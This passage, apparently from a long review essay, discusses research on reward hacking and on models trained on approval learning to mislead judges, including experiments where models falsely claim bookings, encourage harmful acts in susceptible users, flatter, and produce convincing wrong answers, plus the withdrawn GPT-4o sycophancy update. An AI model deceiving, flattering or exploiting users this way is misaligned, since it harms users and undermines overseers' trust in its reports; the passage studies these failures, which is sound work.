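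Moya and colleagues tested the formula in an artificial setting with eight prompts. Each prompt had 48 possible responses, a third of each kind, and each response had four numerical features. The judge initially accepted two thirds of the outputs. The features gave a leakage of −1 and a hack bias of four times the hacked share, so the hacked share should grow at first only if it starts above 25%.

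| Initial hacked share | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Good work during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | Falls throughout |

The rejected outputs also affected the result. Moya and colleagues kept the starting hacked share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses, which changed the leakage. With leakage at +1, good work rose briefly and then began to decline, while at −3 it rose throughout. Two training runs that start with the same acceptance rate and hacked share can therefore end differently.

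They then tried a small language model. It had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule, and the judge checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt included a hint whose last pair was right but whose other digits contained at least one mistake, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

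Twenty rounds of GRPO, with 320 answers in all, raised acceptance from 69.5% to 99.4%. The share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and the hacked share rose from 56% to 98%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs and in five more with a different initial mixture.

This experiment shows how quickly an available shortcut can take over, but Moya and colleagues had made this one unusually available. They taught the model to copy hints, errors outnumbered correct answers at the start, and training had no penalty for drift. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would discover such a shortcut by itself.

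### What the training record cannot guarantee

Moya and colleagues prove that monitors cannot detect accepted errors from the training record alone. They extend the proof to developers' attempts to correct the problem by watching the training run and adjusting it.

No correction based only on the training record can guarantee that it will reduce errors without also reducing good work. Swapping which accepted outputs count as good and which count as errors would leave the judge's verdicts unchanged, so the record and the correction would be unchanged too. A correction that makes errors rarer under the original division would therefore make good work rarer under the swapped one. Ruling out one of the two divisions requires outside information, such as audits of some accepted outputs.

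The argument also covers the penalty for drift, which limits how far the probability of accepted errors can move but not in which direction. A penalty strong enough to make this limit tight also restricts how much training can raise acceptance. For a model that starts with 40% acceptance, the bound in the paper keeps the probability of accepted errors within about 17 percentage points of its starting value if β = 10. But with a penalty that strong, ideal training on a single prompt would raise acceptance only from 40% to about 42%.

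These are guarantees against the worst case, and a particular method may still work on a particular task. Moya and colleagues say so themselves.

### Judges who change their minds

Moya and colleagues assume a fixed judge who accepts all good work. Human raters are inconsistent and reject some good work. The NeurIPS experiments showed that some accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. To that extent, human judgement resembles the random noise that Rad and colleagues studied, and it is harder to exploit than a fixed program.

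This protection weakens when developers train a reward model on the raters' labels. The reward model gives the same output the same score every time and keeps the mistakes that the raters share, so the policy is trained against a fixed judge.

Separating these two kinds of mistake resolves the apparent conflict between studies of noisy rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) are optimistic in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, flipping the verdicts for up to 15% of whole groups of answers kept the best validation reward within two points of a clean run, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts led to a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another study Gupta and Joshi cover, a model trained with 40% of its questions mislabelled scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise, but a model from a different family collapsed with 30%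 mislabelled.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeated mistakes directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can compute, and built particular flaws into the judge. Randomly flipping the judge's verdicts delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

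Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the judge accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was accepting almost all wrong answers by about the fiftieth step, so F in the selection formula had risen to about the same value as T. Nearly every output then received the same reward, and learning stalled.

Gupta and Joshi report that when the judge accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", performance stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct judge. Performance collapsed to 0.6% when the word was "python".

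When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly opened with it and then did the sum properly. When it was "python", they replaced their usual answers with code that they could not run and made up its output, so training them to satisfy the judge made them unlearn arithmetic.

The judge's initial error rate did not predict any of this. Collapse occurred even when the judge accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because hardly any wrong answers contained the trigger then. Egashira and colleagues also found that, in one pair of flaws, the one with the higher error rate did less harm. Rad and colleagues' rule about T − F remains correct at each moment, but measuring F once before training is not enough, because F depends on which bad outputs the model produces, and training changes those outputs.

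Gupta and Joshi report that the model in these experiments did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The arithmetic judge always accepted correct answers, so answering correctly earned more reward than using the trigger. Inconsistent human raters might offer similar protection, but on a hard task where an honest attempt succeeds one time in eight, a trick that works half the time would quadruple the model's reward. Gupta and Joshi also report that, in work on models that could overwrite their own tests, hacking succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

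Judges can also get worse as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker with no reference answer that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. For the strong models, F was therefore 0.83, and T − F could be at most 0.17 even if the checker accepted every correct answer. These figures come from fixed sets of outputs, and no one has measured how far the same decline occurs during reinforcement learning.

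### Good work that the judge rejects

The assumption that the judge accepts all good work is less realistic. In one audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, 38.5% were correct. These were most often rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Cases where only one committee accepted a paper suggest that peer review also rejects good papers, though nobody knows how many.

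Moya and colleagues acknowledge that good work can also decline because the judge wrongly rejects some of it. Training makes all rejected outputs rarer, including the good ones, so the total amount of good work can fall even while the number of accepted errors is falling. Their account of the hacked share still holds among accepted outputs.

When a judge rejects good work, the harm depends on whether the model can do equally good work in a form the judge accepts. It usually can if the judge objects only to the format. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, one judge rejected correct answers in English, and a model got round it by answering in Chinese. But if reviewers regularly reject a whole kind of research, such as careful negative results, a model trained on their decisions would have nothing equivalent to switch to and would produce less of that research.

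### Would graded scores help?

An accept-or-reject label treats all accepted outputs alike, whereas a score lets training favor some over others. Under ideal training on scores, each output's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). If good outputs score 0.9 and passable-looking errors score 0.7, with β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of good outputs to errors by e², or about seven. A label that accepted both would leave that ratio unchanged. But if the judge overrates the errors and these scores are swapped, training multiplies the ratio of errors to good outputs by e² instead.

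Best-of-N selection shows the danger more clearly. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are good, 1% are errors to which the judge gives the highest possible score, and the judge recognizes the rest as bad. If the judge only accepts or rejects, the good outputs and the top-scoring errors both pass, and a random pick among accepted outputs is an error about 3% of the time, however many candidates the developer draws. If the developer instead keeps the output with the top score, it is an error whenever the candidates include one of those errors. That happens 15% of the time with sixteen candidates and 63% with a hundred.

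Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, as the number of candidates grows, the average true quality of the chosen output can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise to a single peak and then fall, or fall to a single low point and then rise. They call the peak the "hacking threshold", because drawing more candidates beyond it raises the score but lowers the quality.

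The title of their theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because steady improvement is one of the four possibilities. The theorem also assumes that no two outputs have the same score, so it does not apply to accept-or-reject labels, where ties are normal. With those labels and random picks among the accepted outputs, true quality moves in one direction as the number of candidates grows. It rises if T is higher than F and falls if T is lower, levelling off at the value given by the selection formula. A coarse label thus limits how much best-of-N selection can gain or lose. Reinforcement learning has no such limit with either kind of label, because it changes which outputs the model produces.

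Khalaf and colleagues propose stopping at the threshold, or choosing among the candidates with some randomness instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Their tuning method finds the right setting from a sample of outputs with both the judge's score and a true score. It therefore needs the same outside information about quality that a developer would need to correct an accept-or-reject judge.

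A graded score is more useful than an accept-or-reject judgement only if it tracks quality among the outputs that would be accepted. Reviewers' scores barely predicted the later citations of accepted NeurIPS papers, so training a model on those scores instead of the final decisions might have done little more to teach it which accepted papers were good.

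## Misleading the people who judge

Most of the faulty judges in the previous experiments were programs with simple flaws, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word. People have other weaknesses. They respond to flattery, believe confident arguments, and can't object to what they don't see. Two groups of researchers have tested whether training on approval teaches a language model to exploit these weaknesses. One group simulated the users, and the other had real people judge the trained models.

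### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a model over many rounds with KTO, the method for learning from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. In each round, the current model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and another language model, instructed to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations got a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down. The model then trained on those labels, and the rounds continued until the ratings levelled off.

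The researchers ranked conversations this way because the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to press a button only occasionally. The labels are therefore relative, so some conversations get a thumbs up in every round even if none would have especially pleased a real user.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. They trained it in four settings where a bad reply could earn a better rating than a good one.

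| Setting | Why a bad reply wins approval | What the model learned | Average rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants permission for something harmful, such as drinking or theft | To encourage it | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this | To report success, or to steer the user away from booking | 2.9 → 8.3 |
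| Action advice | A user who takes the risk enjoys it at first and rates later replies more highly | To leave out the dangers | 8.4 → 9.5 |
| Political questions | The user's opinion is obvious from the question | To agree, however extreme the opinion | 6.8 → 9.6 |

In one booking conversation, a couple wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary. The reservation system returned an error and an instruction not to give false information. The trained model replied that it had "successfully booked a table". In other conversations, it kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

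Action advice affects the rating less directly, because the model influences what the user does and the user's experience then influences the rating. One simulated user with a transplanted organ asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine. The trained model suggested that one missed dose wouldn't make much difference. The user skipped it and reported feeling wonderful, and the model congratulated them.

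Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of the action-advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the method explores only through random variation in the model's replies. It also appeared in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, which only trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably.

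Some of what the model learned carried over to other settings. After training on action advice alone, it lied consistently about bookings, and its rating from booking users rose from 2.9 to 7.7. Training on bookings, however, did not change the action-advice rating.

### Targeting a small minority

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad replies. This is plausible for bookings, because users cannot see the failed tool call, but much less plausible for therapy conversations, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group, who rewarded sound advice. The model could read a short stored profile of each user, which described susceptible users as easily led and the others as independent.

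Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. The ratings below show why training favours this. The last column averages the two groups' ratings, weighted by each group's share of users in that experiment.

| Therapy-talk model | Susceptible users' rating | Other users' rating | Average with 2% susceptible |
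|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained only on susceptible users | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

A model that encouraged everyone would do terribly in this mixed population, so training on it rewards the model for telling the two groups apart. The susceptible users account for only about a tenth of the rise in the average rating, so a developer watching that average would mostly see ordinary users getting a little happier.

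The researchers illustrate the difference with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. Both versions send the same message, and only the character traits in the profile differ. The model praises the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offers to help him find its causes. It advises the gullible Mateo to shout more often and with more passion.

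A profile that calls someone gullible is an obvious clue, so Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious ones, this time with half of the users susceptible. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the "gullible" profiles, and the researchers suggest that the word may have made it more careful at first. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from their later replies. It still learned to do this, though less accurately, and was harmful in about 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

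In a post about the paper, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of susceptible users in the training data matters, not their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. They found that changing the share made almost no difference to how badly the model treated susceptible users. If they are right, a service that trains on a million rated conversations could have 20,000 examples to learn from at a share of 2%. However, they tested the 2% share only with explicit profiles, so it remains open whether a model could identify such a small group from subtle clues.

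### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. The examples came from two public collections of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. This reduced the harm slightly in some settings and hardly at all in others, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data.

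They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a grader to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that turned the rejected conversations into extra thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

In therapy talk and political questions, the grader recognised most of the bad replies, and by the end of therapy-talk training it was rejecting nearly every conversation. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the conversations that passed. Mildly indulgent replies got through the filter and earned better ratings than firm ones, and Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated from this difference to extreme replies that were never rewarded in training. Their ranking probably made this easier, because a ranking can give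 the mild reply a thumbs up and the firm one a thumbs down, whereas the labels would favour neither if users accepted both.

In booking assistance, the filter led the model to stop falsely claiming that it had made bookings and to start talking users out of wanting them. The grader's input included the tool's error messages, and its instructions explained that the user could not see them and that hiding an error was deceptive. One user was considering a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the filtered model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The grader usually let such replies through, and users would also find them harder to recognise as deceptive than a false claim of a booking.

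Standard tests mostly failed to detect any of this. The table gives scores on two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one test of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. Higher scores are worse.

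| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

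The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model. The one trained with added safety data scored much better than the original, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are artificial. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and harmful decisions don't reliably lead to a good mood. They did not run the tests on real users because repeatedly deploying and retraining the model would have been expensive and, in settings like these, ethically questionable.

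Their main defence is that the simulated users only need to resemble a small minority of real ones, since training can find that minority. They expect such people to exist because some users like to have their opinions confirmed, some give their rating before the harm appears, and some deliberately reward bad behaviour. The booking problem could affect any user, because people can't rate what they can't see.

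This answers only part of the objection. The experiments show what training does when some users consistently reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so or how consistently. The simulated susceptible users were unusually consistent, giving good ratings only to replies that encouraged them. Real people rate replies rarely and for many reasons, which would weaken the signal. However, some companies already train on their users' reactions and have far more of them.

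The researchers also instructed the simulated users to prefer encouragement, so it is not very surprising that a model trained to please them became encouraging. The stronger findings concern behaviour that nobody specified, such as talking users out of a booking once the filter had blocked the lie.

### Real raters with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

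The first task was reading comprehension. A 7-billion-parameter model was given a long passage and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' replies.

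The second task was programming. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they observed how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward predicted a person's verdicts almost as well as another person's verdicts did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

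After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from the original and the trained models, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged nearly 4,000 words, far too long to read in that time. Programmers had ten minutes per answer and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

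| | Reading, reward from similar arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three, and it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it compares how convincing their mistakes were. In the first column, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. If about half of those answers were correct, the raters must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, and selecting answers by their verdicts would have lowered the share of correct ones.

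Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes with the trained models, so a few gullible raters could not have caused the result. The raters had not stopped trying either, since programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. As a check on the method, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

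On the reading task, both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models invented more relevant evidence and argued more consistently. One answer about open-access publishing included made-up statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, which was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. Its faulty programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's clearer attempt passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater caught its error.

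Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such probes had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but in Wen and colleagues' study the probe did little better than chance.

### Bugs in the experiment

The study appeared at ICLR 2025, and many people took it as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for ICLR 2026. Carroll had also co-led the experiments with simulated users. The three had planned to build on Wen and colleagues' code, but noticed that each model they trained with it chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

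The code cut each reading passage to about 480 tokens, or word fragments, although the passages averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 89% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without the passage. The policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, so training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded.

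The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

They reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read passages of that length, and rewrote the prompts so the model reasoned before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

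In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot be the whole cause of the original pattern, although the post's summary attributes the hacking entirely to it. The change of model or prompts must also have helped, but the team did not test the two separately. Each run needed eight large processors for about three days, and their budget was tight.

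They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. But a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance is still bypassing the task. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong answers, a rate that can rise without any fall in accuracy. The rerun did not include human raters, so it can't show whether the corrected model's mistakes were more or less convincing.

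Wen's team replied that the flaws were part of the design. Real raters don't have time to read long articles, so a reward model without the passage imitates them, and many developers cut off long inputs to save computing power. The team still described the model's deception as unintended, because they had not instructed or trained it to deceive anyone, though they accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

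The reply is not fully convincing. The original paper did not mention either limitation and presented its setup as standard practice. The earlier studies that the team cites to justify withholding the passage also gave judges some help, such as marking which quotations were genuine or letting a second model argue the other side. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a passage would also normally let the model read it.

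Even so, the results from human raters are still valid for these particular models. People accepted many more of their wrong answers, and on the reading task they did so with the passage in front of them. A model trained to convince a judge who can't check the evidence can therefore also convince people who can check some of it. The study gives much weaker support to the claim that ordinary training has this effect. The programming result supports it better, since its reward closely imitated what raters do, but nobody seems to have repeated either part with human raters and a corrected setup.

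### Persuasion, concealment and targeting

The models in these experiments won approval by persuading people, hiding things from them and picking out the susceptible ones. These methods can occur together, but they depend on different weaknesses, so a remedy for one may not work against another.

Persuasion misleads raters about evidence they can see. The readers had the passage and the argument but still reached the wrong conclusion, partly because three minutes was not enough to check one against the other. More time, or a tool that marks invented quotations, would help.

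Concealment depends on what the rater can't see, so giving the rater more time doesn't help by itself. Someone whose booking has failed won't learn of the failure by rereading the confirmation, and a programmer who tries only simple inputs won't find a bug that appears with large ones. The rater needs the missing information. Using an AI grader that could see the booking errors stopped the lies, but the model then turned to persuasion, which that information didn't prevent.

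Targeting requires information about the judge. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so Williams and colleagues expect their verdicts to be harder to game than those of users. A chatbot that remembers its users, or talks to them at length, has much more information about them.

A model can also target people without any training on their approval. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in a business's instructions to its assistant. Twelve of them used a customer's distress or lack of money as an argument for the option they were promoting. One airline assistant normally recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher. When its instructions favoured the voucher, it told a customer who was short of money to take the voucher because things were tight. Among the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised this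 exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than mentioning that money was no problem. Such behaviour in a deployed chatbot therefore doesn't show that approval training caused it.

Approval would not necessarily correct it either. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI advisers with a hidden objective multiplied people's odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Training on those ratings would have rewarded the advisers for the manipulation.

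*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. As Jiang and colleagues summarise it, the study involved 10,101 people, and how often a model tried to manipulate them did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. The simulated-user experiments measured what the model wrote and how another model reacted, so they provide little evidence of how many real people would have followed the first model's advice.

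A model can mislead the people who judge it without planning to deceive them. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users to write out its reasoning before it answered. It sometimes wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, the model was told in the prompt that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this particular user. It concluded that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. A monitor that searches the reasoning for an admission of bad intent would miss cases like this.

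Selective targeting also makes testing harder, because a test has to look like a conversation with a susceptible user. A reader of Williams and colleagues' post asked whether developers could include each user's stored profile in the standard tests. Williams and colleagues replied that this would be cheap enough to do regularly and would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour, but not all of it.

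## Pleasing users and avoiding their judgement in deployed products

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each published accounts of training models on their users' reactions. Some of these models learned to please users rather than give better answers, much as the models trained on simulated users did. One of Cursor's models also learned to avoid producing work that could get a bad verdict.

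### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, but they do so for only about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward. They chose hearts over thumbs up because hearts better predicted whether new users would come back. Users whose share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

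They labelled a reply 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't, so a 0 usually meant the user had done nothing. They then collected a million labelled examples, raising the share of hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart. Given one new reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

The hearts were biased. People often gave one as they ended a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. People rarely gave a heart to a refusal, even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues found that filtering out such examples barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Their reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

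Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both based on expert raters' judgements, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. Training repeatedly drew four replies to a prompt and moved the model towards the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drift. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

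| | Weight 0 on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in users' heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score from the reward model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Helpfulness and safety both got worse, although the paper's introduction says that the training maintained them. The helpfulness score comes from a model of how raters choose between two replies. In that model, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time.

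The version with the highest weight began closing conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, because only that version repeated its goodbyes, but the share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled in the version with the lower weight too.

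The goodbyes account for little of the rise in hearts. If unnecessary goodbyes attract hearts at twice the average rate, as natural ones do, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the 28% rise must have come from other changes, and Han and colleagues believe the main one was tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. If Meta had banned the word "bye", it would have removed the most obvious symptom, but most of the rise in hearts would have remained.

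### Why a 0.95 correlation was not enough

Before using the reward model for training, Han and colleagues tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They compared its average score for each version's replies to 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95.

Nobody had trained those ten versions to raise the score. Their goodbyes mostly came when a satisfied user was leaving, so a reward model could predict hearts well without distinguishing the goodbye from the satisfaction. A model trained on the score can say goodbye without satisfying the user. Those ten versions rarely did this, so testing the score on them gives little evidence of how well it works once a model does it often.

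The correlation also measured agreement with hearts, which are only a proxy for quality. In the two versions trained on hearts, the reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, and actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall within the margin of error of the live results. The score therefore still predicted hearts fairly well after this amount of training, but hearts and helpfulness moved in opposite directions. The link between hearts and returning users has a similar weakness. Satisfied people may both give hearts and come back, but a cheerful farewell that gets someone to give a heart won't necessarily make them return.

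When a model is optimised harder against a score, the score can stop predicting even what users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta judged each new version partly by how often a reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's. Successful versions usually had a preference rate of 50% to 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on conversations from real users, but engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9% in a seven-day test. On conversations from internal testing, version 12's preference rate had been only 43.7%. The team now treats a large gap between the two preference rates, or a rate above 65%, as a warning.

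Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict thumbs up, but decided not to use them directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs up to a final answer rather than the clarifying question that led to it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave a thumbs up at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common. The share of positive reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a predictor could do well by recognising the kind of conversation without assessing the reply. The team used the predictors only to help rank candidate replies for the training data.

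### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale in April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

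In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

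Changes to a reward can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary reward, and 0.2 higher on each of two new signals. With either new signal alone, the flattering reply still scores 0.1 lower overall, but with both it scores 0.1 higher, and training starts to favour it. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same pattern, in which each change "had looked beneficial individually". Neither post reports a test of the update without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can say how much that data contributed.

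OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The update, known internally as HH, had beaten several other candidates in the user trial. People preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on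 testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The reporters also give a simpler cause, that the training had put too much weight on conversations users liked.

The most vocal users complained as soon as the model was released. One of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

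OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when user trials looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI said less about the reward itself. In April it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, and in August it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how. The August post also treats daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on daily returns, so that measure would not have stopped it. Measuring satisfaction later helps only if people come to regret flattering answers, and some may keep returning for them instead.

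### Cursor's code suggestions

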